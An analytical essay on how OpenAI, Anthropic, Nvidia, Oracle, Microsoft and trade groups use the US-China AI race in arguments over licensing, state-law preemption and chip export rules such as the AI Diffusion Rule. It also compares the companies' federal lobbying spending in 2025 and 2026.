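In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new federal agency license the most capable models and revoke the licenses of companies that broke the rules. Even then, he did not support all regulation, and that same month he warned that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the rules being drafted there. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. On May 8, 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee, at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

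DeepSeek could explain part of this change. When a rival is close behind, each month spent waiting for a licence does more harm. But that is also an argument for a fast licensing agency, and the risks Altman described in 2023 remained. The government had also changed, and the new president had revoked his predecessor's AI order.

Commercial interest is too easy an explanation for Sam Altman's change of position on licensing. In 2023 a licence might have kept smaller rivals out of the market. By 2025 OpenAI was releasing models every few months and had more to lose from waiting for approval. He may also simply have changed his mind.

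OpenAI's requests for public support became more specific over the same year. On October 27, 2025, Lehane wrote to the White House again, asking it to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment, and to aim for 100 gigawatts of new power capacity a year. He cited China's much faster construction of power plants. That comparison supports building more power plants, but it doesn't show that data centers need a tax credit.

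In early November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" the financing of AI chips, then took the word back. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. The March filing had listed guarantees among the ways to fund data centers for the industry as a whole, not OpenAI specifically, but OpenAI would have been one of the companies most likely to benefit. Private companies could also provide guarantees, as Nvidia later did when it promised to cover payments on OpenAI's Ohio campus.

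### The preemption fight

On May 22, 2025, two weeks after Altman's testimony, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts supporters' warnings that the United States would lose the AI race to China without the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Some Republicans who opposed it, such as Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, wanted to keep state protections for children and musicians, so the vote is weak evidence of what senators thought about the race with China.

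Supporters failed to attach preemption to that year's NDAA, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, required the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened some states' broadband funding. It also required White House staff to draft a federal law. The order could not cancel any state law by itself. Lehane had acknowledged in a footnote to the March filing that preemption would take an act of Congress.

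By the summer of 2026, members of Congress were negotiating over what opponents of state AI laws would have to accept in exchange for blocking them. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of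 state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In July the White House's departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out a formal licensing system, but the administration was already using emergency powers to delay the most advanced models. The blogger Zvi discusses Krishnan's remarks in *AI #176 Part 2*.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft combined the override of state laws that OpenAI had requested in 2025 with a power much like the licensing that Altman had proposed in 2023 and later rejected. That month, several frontier labs' chief executives called for a slowdown in AI development, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation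 Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Companies and their critics had meanwhile taken the dispute into the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money.

### Would deregulation help win the race?

Abiri's term for trading safety rules for speed is the "Regulation Sacrifice". Many critics of the race framing say that the race is a myth or that countries should cooperate. Abiri sets those objections aside and asks whether deregulation would deliver the security its supporters promise. He thinks it could do so only if three things were true:

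1. The lead that a country gains by deregulating lasts.
2. Safety rules slow companies down substantially.
3. The security gained from moving faster outweighs the danger of having fewer safeguards.

He rejects all three. Against the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Against the second, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he cites research that has generally found environmental regulation to have small effects on competitiveness. Against the third, he warns that deregulation would leave countries more exposed to propaganda and cyberattacks now, to biological weapons later, and eventually to systems that nobody can control. He adds that all countries end up less safe if each of them reasons this way.

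Lehane and Abiri both start from a shrinking American lead. Lehane treats the small lead as a reason to remove anything that might slow American companies, while Abiri treats it as a reason not to give up much for an advantage that will soon be gone. Which argument is stronger depends partly on how much a lead of a few months matters, and therefore on whether AI advances build on themselves, as the National Security Commission believed.

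The best reply on the labs' behalf accepts Abiri's first point. If capabilities spread this fast, American rules can't stop dangerous ones from appearing elsewhere, and the United States would take on the disadvantages of delay while getting only part of the protection. His comparison with environmental rules is also imperfect, because an emissions standard applies to every car sold in a country, including imports, but a Chinese lab can train a model and publish it without asking any American regulator.

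That reply holds for rules that delay the training or release of models. It is much weaker for rules on reporting accidents, screening orders for synthetic DNA or protecting models from theft, which make Americans safer whatever China does and need not take much time. So Abiri argues convincingly against removing safety rules in general, but he doesn't show that any particular rule does more good than harm. How much such rules slow the labs is a factual question that environmental law can't settle. Readers who discount OpenAI's filing because of who wrote it may also want to consider that Abiri teaches at Peking University, though they can check his argument without trusting him.

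### Anthropic as a test case

Anthropic argues that competition with China justifies restricting chip exports, but it rejects the usual conclusion that competition also justifies lighter AI regulation. One would expect a company with its business interests to support export controls, as it supported the GAIN AI Act, so its support is weak evidence that the controls work.

Anthropic's stated reasons are more useful than its motives for judging its request. In its 2025 filing, the company argued that the H20, the chip Nvidia made for China, is weaker than the H100 for the first stage of training but very good at generating text, which newer training methods require in large amounts. An engineer can check that claim. Anthropic also warned that the theft of a single leading model could undo much of what the export controls achieve. In this case, competition with China does support the request,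 subject to the familiar objection that chip shortages help Huawei.

Commercial interest could also explain support for the safety rules, though less easily. In 2025 Anthropic backed SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. Anthropic said in its endorsement that the law would formalize what it and many other labs already did, so the cost of complying was low. David Sacks, a White House official and venture capitalist, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", in a post quoted by 404 Media. Regulatory capture usually means that big companies get rules their smaller rivals can't afford. But SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is a poor way to keep out start-ups.

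Anthropic later asked for rules that were riskier for its business. In June 2026 it urged Congress not to block state laws unless it also passed a "rigorous" federal law, and to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Such tests could delay Anthropic's products, but they could also help the company if its models did better on them than its rivals' models. The request is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but not proof.

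Anthropic's critics point to the AI it builds. In February 2026 the company dropped the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, to pause development unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. It reasoned that a company that stopped alone would fall behind and do little to reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development and faster development further weakens commitments. In June Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement. It urged an industrywide pause while preparing to go public (Fortune, 2026).

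On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

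*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out three charges that CAIS made against Anthropic. CAIS said that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it, that it gave up its promises to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The first charge describes a real tension, although a company selling shares has to tell investors about both its prospects and its risks. The second charge, about the promises to pause, is a matter of record.

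The third charge is the most disputed. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes that narrowed SB 1047, and after legislators made many of them, it told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Critics say Anthropic weakened the bill. Defenders say it was trying to save a bill that could not pass in its stronger form, though Newsom vetoed it anyway. The statement itself accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which is a separate complaint that needs its own evidence.

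Some signatories have interests too. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, the open-model platform that Nvidia is buying. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised it. Mary Rasenberger runs the Authors Guild, whose members want AI companies to pay for their books. Most of the others are academics with no obvious stake. They include people who want AI stopped and people who want it developed faster, so a shared commercial motive is unlikely. But few of them would have direct knowledge of Anthropic's lobbying, so their number adds little evidence for that charge.

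Anthropic's position is at least coherent. A company can refuse to stop alone and sincerely want everyone to stop together, just as someone can pay no more tax than the law requires and still vote for higher taxes. But the China argument supports less of what Anthropic does than it may seem to. Export controls could preserve an American lead by slowing China, without any American lab speeding up. And even if the United States must stay ahead of China, that is no reason for Anthropic to stay ahead of OpenAI and Google.

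## How chip and cloud companies argue from market share

Companies that sell chips and cloud computing argue that the rest of the world must use American products, while frontier labs mostly argue that America must build the best AI. The chip and cloud companies made their case most fully in early 2025, when they opposed a rule that would have limited how much AI computing power most countries could buy.

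### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration announced the rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office. The administration's earlier controls had barred China from buying the best chips, but smugglers were bringing them in through other countries. Companies also had good reason to build large data centers where power was cheap and governments were generous, often in countries Washington did not fully trust. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule as an attempt to balance these risks against the industry's need to expand abroad.

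The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips without limit. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could not buy advanced chips at all. All other countries went into a middle tier, which put Israel, India and Poland in the same group as Yemen. Chips could reach a middle-tier country by four routes. The limits below are measured in Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of the time.

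| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit |
|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 chips per company per year, with no licence |
| Ordinary licensed sales | 50,000 chips per country through 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington |
| A local company that passed a security review | Up to 320,000 chips by the end of 2027 |
| A company from the United States or a top-tier ally that passed a security review | 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, and 25% across all of them |

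Chips that went to approved companies did not count against a country's cap, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Approved American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, but only for the most powerful closed models. Open-weight models were exempt.

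The White House (2025) said in its fact sheet on the rule that it wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". The rule's defenders and critics therefore both wanted a large American market share, but they disagreed about how to get it, and partly about which product should have it.

CSIS explains how the rule could have increased the share held by American cloud companies. A Malaysian company that borrowed heavily to build a data center might have to wait months for permission to fill it with chips, while still making loan payments. An American cloud company that already had approval could install chips at once, so the Malaysian owner would probably lease the building to it. The American company would then gain business in Malaysia, and Nvidia would lose a Malaysian customer.

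### What the companies objected to

Nvidia attacked the Biden administration's export rule on AI chips the day it was announced. Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, wrote that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security, and that it covered technology already found in gaming PCs. He gave no figures and did not mention smuggling. Goldman (2025), in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips*, found the statement unusually blunt for a company that had often left such arguments to trade associations. She also cited a 2024 Wall Street Journal report on a network that was smuggling Nvidia chips into China. That report makes it hard to believe that limits on third countries would have had no security benefit, though the benefit might have been too small to justify them.

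Microsoft's objections were narrower. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published in February, the company asked the new administration to drop the numerical caps but keep the security standards for data centers. It argued that if customers in the middle tier feared an American supplier would run out of permission to expand, they would turn to China instead, as many countries had for 5G networks.

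This point is reasonable, since a bank or ministry that moves its systems to a cloud company expects to stay for years. It also suits Microsoft, which planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, and so could probably meet the requirement to keep half its computing there. Microsoft could also afford the security standards, which a small competitor would find harder to meet.

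Oracle fought hardest, and its executive vice president, Ken Glueck, published three long posts in seven weeks. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Glueck (2024) argued that America should "flood the zone" with its technology before China could. He expected Chinese companies to make up for weaker chips by using more of them, which he called Mario's Law after the video game.

Mario's Law is partly right, because developers do link thousands of chips together, but that requires manufacturing more chips. CSIS cites a projection that China would produce 1.8 million of Huawei's main AI chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would have 14.3 million chips, each more powerful than Huawei's, installed in the United States alone. China would probably keep most of its chips for domestic use. Glueck also supports controls on China itself, which would make little sense if quantity could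 always replace quality.

*Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025) claimed that a draft of the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80%. But according to the figures CSIS uses, more than three-quarters of the world's AI data-center capacity was already in the United States and the top-tier allies. The middle tier was growing quickly and would have mattered more in later years, but Glueck would need a forecast to support a figure close to 80%.

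A month later, in *America Last*, Glueck (2025) divided the 25% limit by the 7% limit and found that a company could fill its allowance in three and a half countries. He concluded that most of the world would get no chips from approved American companies. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion follows only if each company puts the maximum in a few countries and nothing elsewhere. Even then, the remaining countries could buy chips through the other three routes.

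Glueck was more convincing on the security review. To pass it, companies had to meet FedRAMP High, a standard for sensitive US government data. He said the standard requires data centers to be under American jurisdiction, which one in Denmark would not be. If he read the standard correctly, officials would have had to change or waive that requirement.

None of the three posts mentions Oracle's plan to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably put the company over the 7% limit. Microsoft and Oracle are both cloud companies, so from the earlier table of interests one would expect them to take the same position. Where each company was building helps explain their difference in tone.

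### Independent views of the rule

Some of the companies' objections had support from outside the industry. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) agrees with Oracle about the 7% limit, arguing that it added little security beyond the 25% limit and the other requirements. It also agrees with Microsoft that the top tier was too small, and says it should have included Israel, Switzerland and the whole European Union.

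But Carnegie would have kept the tiers. The US government had restricted sales to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly because of smuggling, and smugglers had since appeared in Southeast Asia. Carnegie expected smugglers to move again if the government added controls only in the places where it found them. It also considered the rule too loose in allowing orders of 1,700 chips per company, because a smuggler could set up several shell companies and order that many through each. It proposed lowering the limit to about 300 chips, then doubling it each year for three years as chips improved.

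CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) also endorsed the rule's security aims. The think tank recommended keeping limits on countries rich enough to overtake the United States, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, while making small purchases easy everywhere.

CSIS was more critical, calculating that the caps would tighten each year without anyone changing them. Because the caps fixed total computing power, a country that could buy 50,000 H100s could buy only about 22,000 B200s, Nvidia's next major chip, or 13,000 of the later GB300s. Those chips would do the same total work, but the computing power needed to compete would keep rising. Officials had not said what the caps would be after 2027.

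It worried more that middle-tier countries would slowly drift away from American control. It doubted they would simply switch to Huawei, as the companies predicted, and thought they might instead cooperate on modest systems of their own or build on free Chinese models. America could then lose influence even if China sold them no chips.

### A withdrawal that left the rule on the books

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives three reasons: the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Microsoft had complained about that status in February, but so had India and Israel, so the similar wording doesn't show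 whose complaints influenced officials. On the same day as the announcement, BIS warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's AI chips.

The announcement did not legally rescind the rule. In November 2025, Senator Warren asked Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the announcement. Commerce told the GAO that it had only started rescinding the rule, and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished. BIS had told its staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The law firm Pillsbury notes that this left companies to decide for themselves how much risk to take.

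In February 2026 Commerce sent other agencies a draft of the promised replacement, according to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13, and an official called it preliminary. The administration had abandoned Biden's rule as too restrictive, but it still hadn't decided how to deal with smuggling.

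### The argument link by link

Chip and cloud companies argue that foreign sales pay for American research and lead the world's developers to learn American software. Customers then come to depend on American technology, they argue, which gives Washington political influence. Each claim depends on different conditions, and some of the claims are much stronger outside China than inside it.

| Link | What it needs | Outside China | In China |
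|---|---|---|---|
| Selling keeps rivals out | A rival that has enough chips to replace American ones | Varies by country and over time | Huawei is ready to sell, but Beijing can also block American sales |
| Developers learn American software | Code and skills that are hard to move to other chips | Plausible | Plausible, but Beijing wants them to switch |
| Sales pay for research | Sales that add to the total, not chips diverted from another buyer | Yes, when supply is plentiful | Yes, when supply is plentiful |
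| Customers stay dependent | Switching that costs more than staying | Plausible for some years | Doubtful in the long run |
| Dependence brings influence | A threat to cut supply that is believable but does not scare customers away | Possible, especially with friendly governments | Weak, because Beijing is preparing for a cutoff |

Chip and cloud companies often argue that exports keep rivals out, citing industries that China came to dominate. Breaking Defense (2025) uses the example of drones. The United States limited its drone exports, and Chinese products arguably took over the world market as a result. Oracle and Microsoft used the example of telecommunications, which is weaker because Oracle's Glueck himself attributes Huawei's success to low, subsidized prices. It shows that China can win a market, but not that American export controls would cause it to. China also had plenty of drones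 and telecommunications equipment to sell, whereas in early 2025 it was short of AI chips.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association with 80 member companies, wrote to congressional leaders that China was tripling its chip production. ITI (2025) used this to oppose the GAIN AI Act and a bill to track exported chips. It feared the tracking bill would let Chinese companies advertise their own chips as "tracking-free". In 2026 ITI's president, Jason Oxman, told a House subcommittee that Huawei was looking for AI chip customers in the Middle East and Southeast Asia, citing a Bloomberg story from July 2025. To test this part of the argument, one would want to know how many chips Huawei delivered.

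Programmers who learn CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, write code that works best on those chips. CSIS adds that a customer leaving an American cloud would have to move its data, retrain its staff and rebuild its applications. These obstacles to switching are real, but they don't depend on every sale; a country that already has many CUDA programmers will not lose them because one order falls through.

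Oxman says American chip companies spend an average of 20% of their revenue on research and development. At that rate, losing $1 billion in sales would mean about $200 million less for research. The trade association also says that about three-quarters of the American chip industry's sales in 2023 were outside the United States. But that figure covers every kind of chip, including those in phones and cars, and every foreign country, including the top-tier allies, so it is little help in estimating what AI companies would lose from limits on the middle tier.

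According to CSIS, the Diffusion Rule would have kept countries tied to American technology only if complying with American rules cost less than switching, alternatives stayed inefficient, and China's technology improved more slowly than Washington expected. A looser policy would also need the last two conditions. China poses a further difficulty, since the industry's own letter says Beijing aims to eliminate American technology from its systems. If so, sales to China are unlikely to prevent its independence, though they may delay it by an amount that would have to be determined from evidence.

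The claim that market share brings political influence is in tension with the rest of the argument. Another country's dependence is useful to Washington only if it can threaten to cut that country off, but the companies oppose limits because customers who fear being cut off will leave. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026), Flynn, a senior vice president at the same trade association, told a Senate committee that the European Union was considering a proposal driven by fears of an American "kill switch", and he wanted Congress to avoid feeding those fears. That is sensible advice for a seller, but following it means giving up some of the influence that the sales are supposed to provide.

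Carnegie describes this as a choice among control, promotion and leverage. A government can pursue some of each, but more of one usually means less of another. Anyone who claims that exports will achieve all three needs to explain how.

Flynn makes nearly the opposite argument about chipmaking tools. He wants allied governments to restrict their companies' sales of these tools to China, because Chinese factories use them to make competing chips. The two positions are consistent, since selling chips can take business from Huawei, while selling tools can help Huawei make more chips. Restricting allied sales also suits American toolmakers, which already face tighter controls than their Dutch and Japanese competitors.

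### Chips, rented computing and models

The phrase "American AI" covers products with different sellers and different risks, and an argument that works for one may not work for another.

When Nvidia or AMD sells a chip outright, the buyer can move it, resell it or smuggle it to China. The US government can block future sales, but it can't easily get the chip back. The Diffusion Rule capped chip exports mainly to reduce this risk and to keep foreign companies from gathering enough chips to train a leading model.

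A cloud company that rents out computing power keeps the chips. Glueck used this to argue that Oracle's data centers abroad were safe, because Oracle knows where its chips are and how customers use them. He is right that this makes smuggling much less likely. But a Chinese company could still rent the chips and train a model on them, so CNAS wanted either to keep the controls on model weights or to require checks on anyone renting very large amounts of computing power.

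Chinese companies were already renting data-center space in Southeast Asia. CSIS reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia by 2027. In its 2025 letter, the trade association nevertheless warned that a bill to control remote access to chips could harm American competitiveness, and asked Congress to make the bill more specific. Cloud companies can fairly say that renting out chips is safer than selling them, but how much safer depends on how well they check who their customers are. Carnegie notes that a foreign government could also seize a data center on its territory.

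A company that sells access to a model over the internet does not give customers the chips or the weights. It can cut off a customer immediately, so this product gives Washington the most direct influence. The main risks are that customers will use the model to do harm, or will train a competing model on its answers, which is known as distillation. Flynn asked Congress to act against distillation.

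The Cato Institute also argues that foreign customers' use of a model produces data that developers need for research. That benefit could apply to OpenAI or Google, but Nvidia learns little about how people use AI from selling chips. Some of the benefits a company lists may therefore not apply to the product it sells.

### Market share as government policy

At the White House, David Sacks measured success in the AI race by market share. Unlike "leadership", market share can be counted, but the result depends on what one counts. Nvidia could sell more chips abroad while American cloud companies lost customers to the foreign firms that bought those chips. A chip sale to China would also count as a success, even if the buyer used the chips to train a model that took customers from OpenAI.

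Market share also doesn't show whether anyone is using AI well. If a ministry buys a data center from an American company and leaves it half empty, America's market share still rises. Kennedy (2026), in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, argues that the contest is about whose technology the world deploys rather than who has the most capable model, but also observes that many emerging markets are not prepared to deploy the models they can get.

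In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. It invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers the whole American AI stack as a package, and the government helps them sell it. The program gives chipmakers, cloud companies and labs a shared interest in promoting exports, although they disagree about export controls.

By June 2026 the industry wanted the program made permanent, and Flynn asked Congress to write it into law through the Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act. He cited the program's aims and what he said was a $235 billion global AI market, but no sales the program had produced. That figure came from a 2024 estimate of worldwide AI spending, so it was out of date and included American customers.

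Announced deals alone would not show that the program works either. American cloud companies already led the world market before it began, and many of their foreign projects would have gone ahead without it. Better evidence would be a contract that a Chinese supplier nearly won, or one that depended on American government finance. Counting installed chips rather than signed agreements would also help.

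In the same testimony, Flynn asked Congress not to write technical limits for export controls into law, arguing that technology changes too quickly. That is a good reason to leave the details to BIS. Still, the industry wanted export controls to be easy to change and export promotion to be hard to reverse, as one would expect from companies that sell abroad.

### When labs and open models use the argument

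Frontier labs also talk about market share when they have products to sell abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers to help governments build data centers and provide ChatGPT to their citizens. OpenAI presented it as a way to spread "democratic AI" as an alternative to authoritarian versions, although its first partner, the United Arab Emirates, is not a democracy.

The project could still be justified, since the Emirates have money and energy and might otherwise have worked with a Chinese company. But that justification is about keeping China out, and "democratic" then describes the supplier's country rather than the customer's. OpenAI also wanted partner countries to invest in Stargate, its data-center building program, so the project could bring the company capital as well as customers.

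Companies have extended the argument to open-weight models, as in a 2026 industry letter that Anthropic did not directly sign. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so not signing is consistent with its commercial interests, though a missing signature is weak evidence of what a company thinks.

The argument from market share only partly applies to free models. Downloads bring in no revenue, so they don't directly pay for research. Washington can't withdraw a model once people have copied it, so it has little leverage over the people using it. Developers may still keep building on the model they learned first and adopt its maker's standards. CSIS took that possibility seriously in 2025, when it warned that limits on American chips might push other countries toward Chinese open models. But an American open model can run on Huawei's chips, and a Chinese one on Nvidia's, so a model's popularity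 doesn't determine which country's chips will sell.

### When chips are scarce

The argument has a more basic problem if American companies cannot get all the chips they want. Each chip sold abroad is then one they can't use, which was also an issue in the dispute over the GAIN AI Act. Under those conditions, exports raise America's market share abroad but slow the growth of its own computing power.

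Scarcity also weakens the claim that foreign sales fund research. If an American customer would have bought the same chip at a similar price, selling it abroad adds nothing to Nvidia's revenue. So if Nvidia says it has more American orders than it can fill, it can't also argue that its research budget depends on foreign customers.

When Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, it denied that Americans were missing out on chips. The claim had some support in 2025, when Microsoft and Amazon said power was a greater problem than chips. It was harder to defend by 2026. The CNAS researchers James Sanders, Janet Egan and Rory Madigan wrote that chip production had become "a binding constraint" on the growth of AI computing that year, and Nvidia itself was reporting limited supply.

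The industry's other reply, made by Flynn, is that sales abroad help companies invest in American manufacturing and research, which could mean more chips for everyone later. This is plausible when manufacturers are unsure whether demand will last, because a wider range of customers makes a new factory less risky. It is less persuasive when American buyers alone would take everything the factory could make. Order backlogs and delivery times would help show which situation applies, but chip companies hold most of that information.

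The objection is also weaker for data centers that American companies own abroad. Carnegie expects the United States to struggle to supply enough electricity, and thinks American companies will need sites in countries such as Canada, Norway and Australia. A chip that would sit unused in Virginia for lack of power is more useful in Norway, where an American company can still use it to serve American customers. That isn't assured if the chip is sold outright to a foreign company.

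## Following the money and the channels of influence

An argument about China or market share can reach an official through a company's lobbyist, a trade association, a think tank or a campaign donor, and one company may be paying for several of them. American law makes some of these payments public, but the disclosure rules differ by channel.

### What a lobbying report contains

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires companies that lobby the federal government to file public reports every quarter. Nvidia (2026) reported spending $1.29 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and listed five areas of work: trade, energy, labor, the computer industry and defense. It named three bills under trade. The Chip Security Act would track exported chips, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review chip sales to China, and the Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to rented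 computing. It also named the next National Defense Authorization Act. Its lobbyists discussed these subjects with both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments, and three White House offices, including the National Security Council.

The report also lists the lobbyists and their past government jobs. Four of Nvidia's five lobbyists had worked in government, including a former legislative director for Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican. Anthropic's lobbyists also include President Biden's former liaison to the Senate and a former chief of staff to a senior House Republican, according to LegiList, a site that compiles these reports. Companies hire such people because they know the procedures and the staff.

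Nvidia did not have to disclose whether it supported or opposed any of the bills, or how much it spent on each. It named no bill in four of the five areas. The report lists agencies but no officials or meeting dates.

The totals are also rough. *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), which OpenAI filed for the last quarter of 2025, asks for a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000 and offers three accounting methods. Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from the tax code, while Anthropic (2026) uses the one in the lobbying law, so small differences between their totals mean little.

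### What the six companies spent

The table gives the companies' own totals in millions of dollars. The dashes are gaps in the published tallies, not quarters without lobbying.

| Company | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.9 | 1.51 | 1.29 | 1.25 | — |
| OpenAI | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 1.2 | — |
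| Anthropic | 0.36 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.97 | — |
| Meta | — | — | 5.8 | — | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet (Google) | — | — | 3.6 | — | 2.9 | 3.57 | — |
| Microsoft | — | — | 2.0 | — | about 2.3 | 2.69 | — |

Most of these figures come from the filings or from Axios's quarterly reports on them. OpenAI's figures for the second and third quarters of 2025 come from the website Ithildin, and Meta's latest total comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Three entries were calculated by subtraction. Nvidia's first and last quarters of 2025 were calculated using a nine-month total from a shareholder document by ICCR, a coalition of investors, and a full-year total of $4.97 million from the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence. Microsoft's first quarter of 2026 was calculated from a half-year total in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene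 pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* reported that Nvidia's lobbying spending tripled in the third quarter of 2025, from $620,000 to $1.9 million. The increase may reflect the GAIN AI Act, which senators introduced that September, Nvidia's effort that summer to resume H20 sales to China, or both; its filing doesn't separate the two. Anthropic, which disagreed with Nvidia about the bill, lobbied on it in the same quarter, and its spending passed $1 million for the first time.

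Anthropic was ahead of Nvidia in direct lobbying in the spring of 2025, before Nvidia's jump, and overtook it again in early 2026. By July its lead had made a headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Any evidence that a rich chipmaker is drowning out its critics would have to come from somewhere other than direct lobbying.

Meta spent about three times as much on lobbying as Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, but much of that went to subjects other than AI. Its lobbyists worked on privacy and children's online safety as well as AI and energy, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

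Published lobbying totals for the same company can differ. For that quarter, Axios reports $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports $5.3 million for Alphabet. Large companies often file under several names, which may explain the gap.

Another common mistake is to add the fees lobbying firms report to the spending their clients report. Clients are supposed to include those fees in their own totals, as LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains, so this counts the same money twice. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 23% from the second. The companies' own totals for the second quarter add up to $4.4 million, and a 23% increase would bring that to $5.4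 million, so POGO, a watchdog group, probably added the outside firms' fees. Its growth rate is still useful, but its total does not belong in a table with the companies' own totals.

### What the totals miss

Companies don't have to report what they spend on public relations, polling or advice. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of TurbineOne, a defense AI company that gets help with its messaging from the lobbying firm Forbes Tate. Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so its fee isn't public.

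Bloomberg Government also estimates that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025. The figure overstates those earnings by including the whole fee whenever a report mentions AI among other subjects, but it leaves out companies' in-house lobbying. The estimate also shows that opponents of the AI companies spend heavily. ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters, paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

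State lobbying is even harder to follow. ICCR cites a study of one company's disclosures in which 25 of 48 states did not reveal the amounts spent. Because much of the fight over issues like preemption takes place in state capitals, federal totals may miss a large share of the spending.

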